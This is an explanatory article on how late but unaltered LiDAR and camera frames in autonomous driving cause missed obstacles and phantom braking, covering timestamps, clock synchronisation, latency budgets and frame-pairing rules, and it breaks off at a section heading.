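# Delayed but Valid Sensor Data in Autonomous Driving: How Stale LiDAR and Camera Frames Cause Missed Obstacles and Phantom Braking

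## What a late sensor frame is

Every measurement a self-driving car uses to steer and brake is slightly old by the time the car responds to it. Normally the lag is short and the designers have allowed for it. A stale frame is a genuine, undamaged camera image or laser scan that is older when used than the software assumes or was designed for.

Suppose a car is waiting to turn across an oncoming lane. Its laser scanner swept the junction 300 milliseconds ago, when a parked van still hid an approaching truck. The truck, travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), has since moved 4.5 metres and come into view. Newer scans are delayed on their way to the computer, so the planning software uses the old one, which shows an empty lane, and starts the turn. The opposite error occurs when the old scan shows a vehicle that has already left the junction and the car brakes hard for an empty road.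 Engineers call this phantom braking. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) produced a missed truck and a phantom obstacle in simulation using old scans with unaltered contents.

### From scan to brake

Most self-driving cars combine several kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour, edges and lighting, so they are good at telling a cyclist from a signpost but poor at measuring distance. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection gives one point in three-dimensional space, and a full sweep gives a "point cloud" of the surroundings. The LiDAR scanner used for *nuScenes*, a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore, returns up to 1.4 million points a second, accurate to about two centimetres (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). Radar reaches further and measures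 speed directly, but its points are sparser and less precise. Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi system uses all three (Waymo, 2026), with 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars, according to Electrek.

A frame here is one camera image or one full LiDAR scan. Shahriar and colleagues give typical rates of 30 to 60 frames a second for cameras and 10 to 20 for LiDAR, but the nuScenes cars ran their cameras at 12 frames a second and their LiDAR at 20. Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* that the robotaxi company Zoox runs both at 10. Researchers often state a delay in frames, so its length in time depends on the sensor's frame rate. A one-frame delay is 100 milliseconds for a LiDAR that scans ten times a second and 50 milliseconds for one that scans twenty times.

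The software that receives these frames traditionally works as a chain. Autoware's *Perception Component Reference Implementation Design*, the documentation of a widely used open-source driving system, separates the first three links:

- Detection finds the vehicles and pedestrians around the car, frame by frame, and estimates where each one is and how it is moving.
- Tracking links the detections of the same object across successive frames.
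- Prediction extends each track into the future.

Planning then chooses a path and speed that keep clear of the predicted traffic, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. An error in a frame's age at the start of this process carries through to every later stage.

The links in the chain run at different rates. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes an Autoware configuration in which one timer triggers perception every 100 milliseconds and another triggers control every 30. The brakes therefore receive about three commands for each perception update, so a steady stream of commands does not show that the perception data is recent. The chain can also be slow even when nothing has gone wrong. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a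 mean of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision on one vehicle running Autoware. At 40 mph, the car travels more than nine metres in that time.

Some manufacturers have replaced the chain with a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands. Tesla made this switch in 2024, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). Its system uses cameras without LiDAR, so it cannot pair an image with an old laser scan, but it can still act on an old image.

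### The timeline of one frame

A frame's capture time is when the sensor measured the scene. Its timestamp is the time recorded on the frame, which should equal the capture time. Its arrival time is when it reaches the computer that will process it, and its time of use is when the detector starts running on it. The frame's age is its time of use minus its capture time.

The table below follows a LiDAR scan completed at 100 milliseconds on a shared clock. The figures are invented, but the order of events applies generally. In the first column, everything runs as designed. In the other two, the scan takes an extra 200 milliseconds to arrive. Those two columns differ only in whether the sensor timestamps the scan at capture or the receiving computer timestamps it on arrival. The last two rows concern a truck approaching at 15 metres per second.

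| | On time | Late, correct timestamp | Late, marked as fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture time | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Timestamp | 100 ms | 100 ms | 330 ms |
| Arrival time | 130 ms | 330 ms | 330 ms |
| Time of use | 160 ms | 360 ms | 360 ms |
| True age at use | 60 ms | 260 ms | 260 ms |
| Age according to the timestamp | 60 ms | 260 ms | 30 ms |
| Truck's movement since capture | 0.9 m | 3.9 m | 3.9 m |
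| Movement the timestamp accounts for | 0.9 m | 3.9 m | 0.5 m |

If a late scan has a correct timestamp, the software can subtract it from the current time to find the scan's age. It can then move the old measurements forward to where the objects probably are now, or discard the scan. Neither option is perfect, but the software can at least detect the delay. With the wrong timestamp, the same subtraction gives an age of 30 milliseconds, which is lower than in the healthy case. The software then places the truck more than three metres from its actual position. Nothing recorded in the frame reveals this error, so detecting it requires another source, such as a second sensor or the car's own motion.

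Timestamps can be wrong even without an attack. Liu, Yu and colleagues, who built timing hardware for the robotics company PerceptIn, point out in *The Matter of Time* (2021) that the simplest way to stamp a camera image is to read the clock when the image reaches the application. The stamp then includes every delay on the way, and those delays vary from frame to frame. They recommend stamping as close to the sensor as possible, where the remaining delay is short and regular enough to subtract. *Interaction of Autonomous and Manually Controlled Vehicles Multiscenario Vehicle Interaction Dataset* (2024) reports this kind of error in ordinary data collection. Its satellite positioning and vehicle-state signals could not be triggered in hardware, so they were stamped on reception, with an observed latency of 0 to 30 milliseconds. Camera and LiDAR frames were also stamped on reception but were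 corrected afterwards, which a car cannot do while driving.

Clocks are another source of error. *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports that timestamps can disagree by up to 100 milliseconds in vehicles that set their clocks by the Network Time Protocol, which ordinary computers use. Liu and colleagues saw up to 20 milliseconds of variation with that protocol in their first product, and about a tenth of a millisecond after they switched to the more exact Precision Time Protocol.

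An attacker can do the same thing on purpose. In an example from Shahriar and colleagues, a scan taken at 163 milliseconds is timestamped 183 milliseconds. The software matches frames by their timestamps, so this 20-millisecond shift is enough to pair the scan with the wrong camera image.

A rotating scanner measures each direction at a different moment, so even an accurate timestamp needs a convention for which moment it marks. Both nuScenes and Zoox stamp a scan with the time the sweep ends. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset recorded by cooperating vehicles, instead adjusts all points to the time of the first one. At ten sweeps a second, a program that mistakes one convention for the other is off by 100 milliseconds even if every clock is correct. Camera conventions differ less. nuScenes stamps an image when the exposure is triggered, and Zoox stamps it when the first row of pixels stops exposing,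 with exposures of 5 to 15 milliseconds.

### Age and misalignment

Fusion means combining data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. *AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which one neural network extracts features from the camera images and another from the point cloud. The detector relates both sets of features to the same three-dimensional space, often as a map seen from above, and looks for objects in the combination. This only works if the image of a truck and the laser points from that truck are matched to the same location. Developers usually train such detectors on synchronised recordings, which contain few examples of mismatches for the network to learn from.

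Fusion makes it necessary to distinguish two quantities. Age compares a frame with the present. Misalignment compares two frames with each other: it is the difference between their capture times. If the detector uses both frames at the same moment, the two are tied together by simple arithmetic:

misalignment = |age of the camera frame − age of the LiDAR frame|

A camera image and a LiDAR scan that are both 300 milliseconds old have zero misalignment, meaning no gap between their timestamps, but both show the road as it was 300 milliseconds ago. If the image is 60 milliseconds old and the scan is 260, the misalignment is 200 milliseconds, and the detector receives two versions of every moving object. Good alignment therefore does not guarantee fresh data, although data that are all fresh cannot be badly misaligned. Yano and Azumi treat age and misalignment as distinct quantities that a driving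 system has to control.

Fan and colleagues illustrate misalignment with real data from a Zoox vehicle passing two stationary vehicles at 30 mph. They replaced the current camera image with one from 0.2 seconds earlier and projected the current laser points onto it. The Zoox vehicle's own movement in that time, about 2.7 metres, was enough to shift the points off the stationary vehicles in the image.

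Research papers do not always use separate names for age and misalignment. Fan and colleagues define "staleness" as the difference in capture time between the camera frame that arrived and the one that should match the newest data received. That difference is zero if every sensor is late by the same amount. Wang and colleagues likewise measure one sensor's offset from a reference sensor. Both definitions suit the study of fusion, but they are closer to misalignment than to age, so a car could score well on either even if all its data were old.

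The Zoox sensors share a common time, and the cameras fire in step with the rotating lasers. But Fan and colleagues note that processing and transmission can delay one type of data more than another, so frames captured together can arrive at different times.

### What "valid" means

Shahriar and colleagues describe the scans in their simulation as "delayed yet valid". The scans are valid because the laser measured their points from real surfaces and nobody has altered them since. A late frame therefore differs from the faults engineers more often plan for.

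Dirt or rain on a camera lens degrades the image in ways software can detect. Waymo's vehicles clean their cameras automatically and rely on LiDAR and radar while a camera's view is limited. Electrical noise also leaves traces in the data. A spoofing attack makes a sensor register things that are not there, for instance by injecting false laser returns, but the false points may break physical rules that real objects obey. A lost frame leaves a gap in the data, and Autoware's documentation advises against camera-LiDAR fusion where such dropouts are frequent, which operators can follow only if they can tell when data are missing.

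A stale frame has none of these symptoms, because it correctly described the road when the sensor captured it. It has the right format and a plausible number of points, and the objects in it have sensible shapes. Tests of content alone cannot show its age. A checksum (a number computed from the data to expose any change in transit) is the same whether the scan is 50 or 500 milliseconds old. A digital signature can prove which sensor produced the scan, but it can prove the scan's age only if it also covers a trustworthy time.

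### How researchers score a detector

Most of the evidence on late frames consists of detection scores. To compute them, researchers compare the three-dimensional box that a detector draws around each object with a box drawn by a person. Box overlap, also called intersection over union (IoU), is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. It ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones.

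The overlap measure is stricter than it sounds. If a box has the right size and direction but sits a distance *d* too far back along a car of length *L*, the overlap is (*L* − *d*) / (*L* + *d*). For a car 4.09 metres long, a shift of 1.36 metres reduces the overlap to 0.5. Liu and colleagues use a vehicle of that length and arrive at a tolerable timing error of 136 milliseconds at 10 metres per second.

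Benchmarks often require an overlap of more than 50%. KITTI, a driving dataset from Karlsruhe, requires 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists in its image benchmark, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012). Waymo sets the same thresholds for three-dimensional boxes. At 70%, the same car can be at most 0.72 metres out of place, a distance it covers in 72 milliseconds at 10 metres per second. A scanner that produces ten frames per second has 100 milliseconds between frames, so at that speed an otherwise perfect detection fails if it is one frame late.

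Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Precision is the share of its boxes that correspond to real objects. If a street contains ten cars and the detector draws twelve boxes, eight of which match, recall is 80% and precision is about 67%. A box displaced too far from its car lowers both, because the car goes unmatched and the box counts as a false detection. Some studies combine recall and precision into their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is about 73% here.

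Detectors also attach a confidence score to each box, and the user sets the minimum score to accept. A lower threshold usually finds more objects but also lets in more false detections. Average precision summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of that number over object classes such as cars and pedestrians.

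To compute mAP, the nuScenes benchmark matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground and averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Caesar and colleagues chose this method because a small position error can leave a pedestrian's narrow box with no overlap at all. A car box that a late scan has displaced by 1.36 metres fails KITTI's 70% overlap rule but still counts as a match at two of the four nuScenes limits. A given fall in mAP therefore does not correspond to the same displacement on the two datasets.

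## Where the delay comes from and how much a car can afford

At 10 metres per second, a car moves far enough in 72 milliseconds for a detection to fail KITTI's 70% overlap rule, and most driving software takes longer than that to turn a scan into a command. Engineers plan for this delay with a latency budget, which allots time to each stage from sensor capture to the car's response. Longer normal delays leave less of that time for an abnormal one.

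Recent measurements cover most of the stages. *A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software* (Betz, Wen and colleagues, 2024) traced Autoware's messages from LiDAR input to control command during 100 simulated drives along a route in Tokyo. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, ASE 2025) timed obstacle detection in Autoware and in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. *FastBEVFusion* (Sanitz, Gülsoylu and colleagues, 2026) presents a camera-LiDAR detector built for speed. The table adds sensor timings from Zoox and the timer settings of one Autoware configuration.

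| Stage | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Camera exposure | 5 to 15 ms | Fan and colleagues |
| Camera readout | 25 ms for an image of 1,000 rows | Calculated from the row time in Fan and colleagues |
| LiDAR sweep | 100 ms at ten sweeps a second, 50 ms at twenty | Follows from the rate |
| Message transport, whole chain | Mean 8 ms, longest 402 ms | Betz and colleagues |
| Waiting for timers, whole chain | Mean 134 ms, longest 1,274 ms | Betz and colleagues |
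| Object detection | 17 to 41 ms in a design built for speed, 116 to 128 ms in Apollo and Autoware | Sanitz and colleagues; Pham and colleagues |
| Tracking | Shares a 100 ms timer with detection | Yano and Azumi |
| Computation for localization, planning and control | Mean 53 ms, longest 624 ms | Betz and colleagues |

The rows come from different systems and computers, so their sum is not the delay of any one car. The chain that Betz and colleagues traced includes localization (the car's estimate of its own position) but not obstacle detection, and their simulated streets had no other traffic. The chain also ends at the control command, after which the brakes need time to build up force. That time counts toward the total delay the car can tolerate.

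### From the sensor to the software

A camera exposes its image and then reads it out row by row. At Zoox's rate of 25 microseconds per row, the bottom of a 1,000-row image shows a moment 25 milliseconds later than the top.

LiDAR is slower. If the software waits for a complete scan from a unit that turns ten times a second, the first points are 100 milliseconds old before transmission begins. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of remote computing for cars, allows 5 milliseconds for camera exposure, scan accumulation and timestamp alignment together, which is far too little for a system that waits for the complete scan.

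Transmission time depends on the size of the message. A nuScenes scan has about 70,000 points, or roughly a megabyte at 16 bytes a point. Betz and colleagues tested the messaging software alone and measured a mean round trip of 0.7 milliseconds for one megabyte on one computer and 2.4 milliseconds on another. In their Autoware simulation, transport made up only 4% of the total delay. On a real vehicle, *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* found that communication within perception took about as long as the detection and tracking algorithms. Message size probably explains part of the difference, because perception moves whole images and point clouds, while the Autoware messages Betz and colleagues observed were no larger than 128 kilobytes.

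Waiting made up the largest share of their total, averaging 134 of 195 milliseconds. Many stages start on a timer rather than when data arrive. A result that just misses Autoware's perception timer waits almost 100 milliseconds for the next one, and a plan can wait another 30 for the control timer. Fusion can add more waiting because cameras and LiDAR run at different rates. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists buffering, timestamp alignment and interpolation between sensors as sources of delay.

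The order in which a processor runs waiting jobs also affects the delay. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026), which covers the messaging framework beneath Autoware, describes an experiment in which prioritizing message-triggered jobs over timer-triggered ones lengthened the total delay. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports that better scheduling, without faster hardware, cut the worst delay from LiDAR to collision estimate by 63%, to under 25 milliseconds. The test used a simulated version of Autoware, so the 25-millisecond figure would not carry over to a car.

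### Obstacle detection and dropped scans

Pham and colleagues ran Apollo on nuScenes recordings and Autoware on simulated traffic. Apollo took an average of 8 milliseconds to find objects in camera images, 116 to find them in LiDAR scans and 4 to fuse the results. The scans arrived every 50 milliseconds, so Apollo could not keep up and discarded 52.7% of them. The tested version of Autoware, which detected obstacles by LiDAR alone, averaged 128 milliseconds and lost 6.8% of its scans.

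Both systems discard scans on purpose. When the detector is free again, it takes the newest scan and skips any older ones. Apollo receives 20 scans a second and processes 8.5, so if it kept them all, the queue would grow by 11.5 scans a second. After ten seconds, a new scan would wait more than 13 seconds to be processed. Discarding keeps the remaining scans recent but leaves longer gaps between them. It also wastes camera processing, because Apollo's fusion waits for a LiDAR result and never uses the camera detections that belong to a discarded scan.

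In a queueing simulation, Pham and colleagues halved the LiDAR rate to ten scans a second, but Apollo's detector still fell behind. When they also assumed fewer than five objects in view, the detector could process 10.5 scans a second. Scans still piled up at times because processing times vary, and a detector that is busy 95% of the time has little chance to catch up after a slow scan.

Apollo's detection time rose by about 0.8 milliseconds for each object it found, on a base of 101 milliseconds, so fifty objects add about 40 milliseconds. One reason is that many detectors propose overlapping boxes for each object and then compare them to remove duplicates. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work in common versions of this step grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. Detection is therefore slowest in dense traffic, where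 a late result is most dangerous. Fewer than 0.3% of the nuScenes scans produced more than 50 detections, so the averages mostly describe lighter traffic.

To test crowded scenes, Pham and colleagues edited the recorded scans. Extra vehicles slowed CenterPoint, a detector used in Autoware, by 11.5 milliseconds on average and raised its estimated share of dropped scans to 16.25%. PointPillars, the Apollo detector, hardly slowed when vehicles were added, but stray points beside existing ones slowed it by up to 6.2 milliseconds. Predicted paths changed little, with the average error in an object's final position growing by at most 0.34 metres. The effect may be larger in other conditions, because no more than two scans in a row went missing and only 18.5% of the cars in the recordings were moving.

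In a complete simulated drive, Autoware had to change lanes within 60 metres while eight other vehicles moved along the adjacent lanes, and it reached its destination in 30 seconds. When Pham and colleagues added four more vehicles, the car stopped and never changed lanes, even when it was safe. The detector was as accurate as before, but the share of scans that took over 100 milliseconds had risen from 13.8% to 23%. Because of the dropped scans, the tracker lost some vehicles for more than a second and treated them as new when they reappeared. Without a history of their movement, Autoware predicted their paths badly, and the planner kept starting again, which took so much computation that the car froze.

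### Overloaded computers

Detection shares the car's computer with other software. In *Integration failures that only appear on real vehicles*, Sanghi (2026), a perception engineer at the industrial vehicle company Cyngn, explains that bench tests can show acceptable average speeds, but on the road dense traffic, logging, networking and health monitoring compete for the same processors and memory. Moving the data is often more of a bottleneck than computing with it.

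In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how long five large neural networks took to turn camera images directly into a planned path on an electric van. The van had the same model of graphics processor as their laboratory, yet three of the networks ran more than 10% slower on it, even with nothing else using the processor. When the van's standard software was also running, the median time for one network, WAM-Flow, rose from 0.90 to 2.66 seconds. Most of the slowdown came from three display tools that had no part in driving. Closing those tools and the added camera's network software cut WAM-Flow's time to 1.21 seconds.

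### Worst-case age

The car goes on using a frame until a result from the next one replaces it. Suppose frames arrive every *T* seconds and each needs *D* seconds to reach the controller. When a result arrives, its data are *D* seconds old. They then age for another *T* seconds until the next result comes in, so:

worst-case age = *T* + *D*

In words, it is one sampling period plus all later delays. If the software drops the next frame, another *T* is added.

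Measurements of DriveVA, another network on the van, fit the formula closely. Huang and colleagues found that a plan took 1.50 seconds to get from camera to controller, including 0.12 seconds to prepare the image and 1.03 to run the network. Most of the rest was spent decoding and publishing the result. New plans arrived every 1.5 seconds, so the formula predicts ages between 1.5 and 3.0 seconds, with a midpoint of 2.25. The measured median was 2.26 seconds and the 95th percentile was 2.93. The typical age of the image in use was therefore more than twice the network's running time.

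The same reasoning gives the time a car needs to react to something new. *End-To-End Latency of Cause-Effect Chains* (Günzel, Teper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes maximum data age, counted from the measurement, from maximum reaction time, counted from the event. If a pedestrian steps out just after the laser has swept past, the LiDAR can't detect them until the next sweep, and that wait counts toward the reaction time.

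With a LiDAR that turns ten times a second, the delays above can total 458 milliseconds before any planning or braking, even when no part of the system is running late. The laser may not pass over the pedestrian for 100 milliseconds, and the sweep may take another 100 to finish. The perception timer can then add 100, detection takes 128, and the control timer can add 30. With average waits, the total is 293 milliseconds.

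Running times also vary, and the rare long ones matter most. The mean delay in the Autoware simulation was 195 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile was 516 and the maximum 1,438. At ten results a second, a delay above 516 milliseconds would occur once every ten seconds on average. The longest delays can also change without a similar change in the mean. When Betz and colleagues ran all of Autoware inside a single container, a package that isolates software from the rest of the computer, the mean fell by 5% and the maximum by 61%.

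Yano and Azumi point out that even the longest delay seen in testing, plus a safety margin, can underestimate the true worst case, while theoretical limits are often too pessimistic to use. They favour stating the probability that a delay exceeds a given limit. Some delays will still exceed the limit, so Autoware keeps duplicate software ready for an emergency stop.

### Late frames in a Zoox log

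Evidence from commercial fleets is scarcer. Fan and colleagues published timing data from 30 minutes of driving in a busy scene, which they chose to stress the system. For each pair of frames, they subtracted the LiDAR timestamp from the camera timestamp and plotted the differences as a histogram.

With no late frames, every difference would lie between −100 and 0 milliseconds, because the scan's timestamp marks the end of the sweep and each camera fires at most one turn earlier. A camera that fires half a turn before the sweep ends normally has a difference of −50 milliseconds. If its image is one frame late, the software pairs the scan with the previous image and the difference becomes −150 milliseconds, whereas a scan that is one frame late makes it +50.

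The histogram had peaks on both sides of the normal range, so the camera was sometimes one frame behind the LiDAR and sometimes one frame ahead. Radar and LiDAR also stayed within one frame of each other. Fan and colleagues used these limits to set the artificial delays in their training data.

They did not report how often late frames occurred, and the plot mixes all cameras and LiDARs. It measures misalignment between sensors rather than the age of their data, so it would not reveal a delay that all the sensors shared.

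### How much delay a car can afford

How much of this a car can tolerate depends on its speed, its brakes and how far it can see. Suppose a stationary obstacle first becomes detectable at distance *R*. The car travels at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *a*. During the response time τ it covers *v*τ metres at full speed, and it then needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. To stop in time, the two distances together must not exceed *R*. The longest affordable response is therefore:

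τ = (*R* − *v*²/2*a*) / *v*

With *R* = 100 metres, *v* = 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and *a* = 6 metres per second squared, braking takes 75 metres. The car covers the remaining 25 metres in 0.83 seconds, which is the most that can pass between the first missed sweep and the moment the brakes take hold.

| Speed | Braking distance | Distance left | Affordable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 33.3 m | 66.7 m | 3.33 s |
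| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 52.1 m | 47.9 m | 1.92 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 75.0 m | 25.0 m | 0.83 s |
| 32 m/s (115 km/h) | 85.3 m | 14.7 m | 0.46 s |
| 34 m/s (122 km/h) | 96.3 m | 3.7 m | 0.11 s |
| 34.6 m/s (125 km/h) | 100 m | 0 m | 0 s |

A speed increase of about 15% removes the whole delay allowance, because the car needs more distance to brake and covers the rest in less time. At 30 metres per second, each extra metre per second shortens the allowance by about 0.19 seconds.

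Braking affects the allowable delay just as much. Sanitz and colleagues assume that a car needs 72 metres to stop from 120 km/h, which corresponds to a deceleration of about 7.7 metres per second squared. At that deceleration, a 100-metre detection range leaves 0.84 seconds before the car must brake. At 6 metres per second squared, it leaves 0.22 seconds. On a surface that allows only 4 metres per second squared, a car at 108 km/h needs 112.5 metres to stop, so it would hit an obstacle detected at 100 metres even with no delay. If rain shortens the detection range from 100 to 75 metres, the 0.83 seconds in the example also fall to zero.

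The Autoware vehicle took a mean of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision, which would leave 311 milliseconds of the 0.83 seconds. If the obstacle appears just after a sweep, waiting for the next one can take another 100 milliseconds. The 200-millisecond transmission delay from the earlier timeline would then use nearly all of the rest, before the brakes had begun to act.

If the car took 1,438 milliseconds to respond, the longest delay in the Autoware simulation, it would travel 43 metres before braking and would still be moving at about 53 km/h when it reached the obstacle. A single late scan may delay braking by less than this if the next scan arrives on time and triggers the brakes instead. But when an overloaded computer causes the delay, the following scans are usually late too.

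### Published budgets and current systems

The traditional target is 100 milliseconds from sensor to control command, and Betz and colleagues still described it as typical in 2024. *Can the Cloud Drive?* keeps 100 milliseconds for quick reactions and allows 300 for slower, deliberate planning. Obstacles can appear much closer than the 100 metres in the highway example, and then even 100 milliseconds may be too long. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second, braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 18.75 metres. The car covers the remaining 1.25 metres in 83 milliseconds, so it must start braking within that time to avoid a collision.

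Small networks can run within these limits. *Beyond Planning* (2026) reports that perception takes about 16 milliseconds per cycle in a system with a 50-millisecond budget. Sanitz and colleagues' detector takes 17 to 41 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 500 for most high-quality fusion detectors.

The large end-to-end models are much slower. On a graphics processor running nothing else, Huang and colleagues measured 63 to 85 milliseconds for conventional driving networks and 0.49 to 4.1 seconds for models that build on language or video generation. *FactorDrive* (2026), whose model writes out its reasoning before choosing a path, reports a mean of 3.46 seconds on an H100, a data-centre processor. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 104 metres in that time.

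Driving tests have produced different results on how much delay a car can tolerate. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, added delays to a simulated car. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 91% of its routes. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, it completed at most 8% and collided on at least 83%. But Huang and colleagues' van, when running a network called LTF, finished all three trips with an extra second of delay, when the network's plans were typically 2.34 seconds old. With two extra seconds, the safety driver had to take over on both trips.

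The van drove at no more than 4 metres per second, which explains part of the difference. The controller's behaviour during the delay also matters. The van's controller kept following the last planned path and used the car's current position to correct its steering. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, the controller instead repeated its last command when a plan missed a 500-millisecond deadline, and the car collided on 80 to 90% of routes. When they froze the camera image for random periods of up to three seconds but kept speed and position current, collisions stayed near their normal rate. An old path remains usable as long as the road ahead has not changed, but a pedestrian who steps out after the last image was taken will not appear in it.

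*SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the developer Hello Robotaxi that reduces the delay by splitting the work between two models. A large video model runs in the background about once a second, while a smaller network adds the current camera images to every decision. In simulated driving, a decision takes 110 milliseconds, compared with 340 to 790 for the stronger models of the same type. The background information is 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old when the smaller network uses it. The designers trained the video model to anticipate the next two seconds, so the information is not stale at that age, but it would become stale if a slow update made it more than two seconds old.

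## How frames are matched, and how a stale one passes

Camera images and LiDAR scans reach the fusion software at different rates and after different delays, so the software compares their timestamps to find which ones show the same moment. This comparison is reliable only if the sensors' clocks agree and every frame carries its capture time.

### A shared clock

No two clocks run at exactly the same rate. If a camera's clock gained 50 microseconds every second, it would be 3 milliseconds ahead after a minute and 180 milliseconds after an hour. Cars with Ethernet networks correct this drift using the generalized Precision Time Protocol (gPTP), a version of the Precision Time Protocol defined in the IEEE 802.1AS standard.

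Stanton (2018), in *Distributing Deterministic, Accurate Time for Tightly Coordinated Network and Software Applications*, explains how the devices' clocks are synchronized. One device, the grandmaster, supplies the time and regularly sends a Sync message. The devices along the route add up the link delay, which is the travel time along each cable, and the residence time, which is how long each network switch holds the message. A Follow_Up message then delivers the original sending time and the accumulated delay. Suppose the grandmaster sends a Sync message at noon, the cables take 1 microsecond in total and a switch holds the message for 300 microseconds. The camera calculates that the message arrived 301 microseconds after noon and sets its clock to match.

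To measure a link delay, one device sends a request at time *t*₁. Its neighbour receives the request at *t*₂ and replies at *t*₃, and the reply arrives at *t*₄:

link delay = ((*t*₄ − *t*₁) − (*t*₃ − *t*₂)) / 2

Subtracting *t*₃ − *t*₂ removes the time the neighbour took to reply, and halving the rest assumes the trip takes equally long in both directions. Cars rarely need this calculation. Samii explains in *Synchronization* that a car's cables have fixed lengths, so engineers can program the delays in advance. They usually choose the grandmaster in advance too, although the standard lets the devices select one automatically.

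The network hardware records these times to within 40 nanoseconds, so heavy network traffic or a busy processor does not affect them. By default the devices synchronize eight times a second, which keeps their clocks within a microsecond of each other. IEEE SA's *TSN for Automotive* (2026) gives the same accuracy for vehicle networks.

Sensors on complete test vehicles are less exactly synchronised, but still well. The two cars that recorded *CATS-V2V* kept all their sensors synchronised to within 1 millisecond. Earlier datasets of this kind typically have timing errors of more than 20 milliseconds. At a relative speed of 72 km/h, a 20-millisecond error displaces an object by 40 centimetres.

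Synchronized clocks do not make the sensors measure at the same time. To align the measurements, *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) triggers the camera with an electrical pulse that the LiDAR sends at the start of each scan. In *UrbanV2X* (2025), sensors without an Ethernet connection cannot join the clock network, so the computer stamps their data using its own clock. That clock is synchronized to satellite time, but the stamp still records when the data arrived rather than when the sensor measured it.

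### The pairing rule

The fusion software keeps the most recent frames from each sensor in a buffer. Shahriar and colleagues describe a widely used way of pairing them. For each image, the software finds the scan with the nearest timestamp and accepts the pair if the gap is within a tolerance. If *C* is the image's timestamp, *L*ₖ is the timestamp of scan *k* and *s* is the tolerance, the rule is:

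choose the scan *k* that minimizes |*C* − *L*ₖ|, and accept the pair if |*C* − *L*ₖ| ≤ *s*

ROS, the messaging framework beneath Autoware, calls the tolerance "slop". Once the software has accepted a pair, it removes both frames from their buffers.

In this example, both sensors produce ten frames a second and the tolerance is 50 milliseconds. The LiDAR completes scans at 100, 200, 300 and 400 milliseconds, but the third scan never arrives.

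| Image timestamp | Nearest available scan | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 ms | 100 ms | 10 ms | Accepted |
| 210 ms | 200 ms | 10 ms | Accepted |
| 310 ms | 400 ms | 90 ms | Rejected |
| 410 ms | 400 ms | 10 ms | Accepted |

With a tolerance of 100 milliseconds, the software would have accepted the third pair. If it handles images strictly in order, it must then match the image from 410 milliseconds with the scan from 500, and every later pair is also 90 milliseconds apart until an image goes missing.

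The research system in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) matches the results of several neural networks with a tolerance of 100 milliseconds. Autoware's simple matching mode defaults to 50 milliseconds. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second always has a scan within 50 milliseconds of any image, so at that setting the software rejects an image only when a scan is missing or already matched to another image.

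Autoware's other mode, the default, is stricter. A rotating laser passes each camera's field of view at a different moment. In the documented setup, the six cameras fire between 10 and 93 milliseconds after the scan's timestamp. Autoware subtracts each camera's expected offset and then allows only a few milliseconds of error.

Users have to measure these offsets themselves, and Autoware's *perception tuning* guide suggests starting with zero if they haven't. In the simple mode, offsets of zero can match an image to the wrong scan. An image from the last camera is taken 93 milliseconds after the timestamp of its own scan but only 7 milliseconds before that of the next one. The software therefore chooses the next scan, in which the laser reaches the camera's field of view 100 milliseconds after the image was taken.

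CATS-V2V measured how much alignment suffers when frames are matched by nearest timestamp, ignoring the LiDAR's sweep. For one recorded clip, the researchers projected three-dimensional boxes from the LiDAR data onto the camera images and compared them with boxes that people had drawn there. With nearest-timestamp matching, 39% of the objects reached an overlap of 0.5. Matching each camera's images to the moment the laser swept that camera's view raised the share to 58%, and matching each object separately raised it to 59%.

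Other pairing methods make different compromises between waiting and accuracy. ROS's *message_filters::sync::ApproximateTime* needs no tolerance because it searches for the set of frames with the smallest spread of timestamps. It often has to wait for the next frame to rule out a better match, which can add about one frame period, or 100 milliseconds at ten frames a second. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* describes two alternatives. SEAM takes the earliest frames that fit within a maximum gap set by the user. LatestTime combines the newest frame from every sensor whenever any new frame arrives, with no maximum gap. If a camera stops sending images, LatestTime keeps combining its last image with each new scan.

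According to the ROS documentation, the output of ApproximateTime depends only on the timestamps, so the method is safe to use after any network or processing delay. Such delays don't change which frames are paired, but the software also doesn't reject a frame for being old.

### Three faults in the same scan

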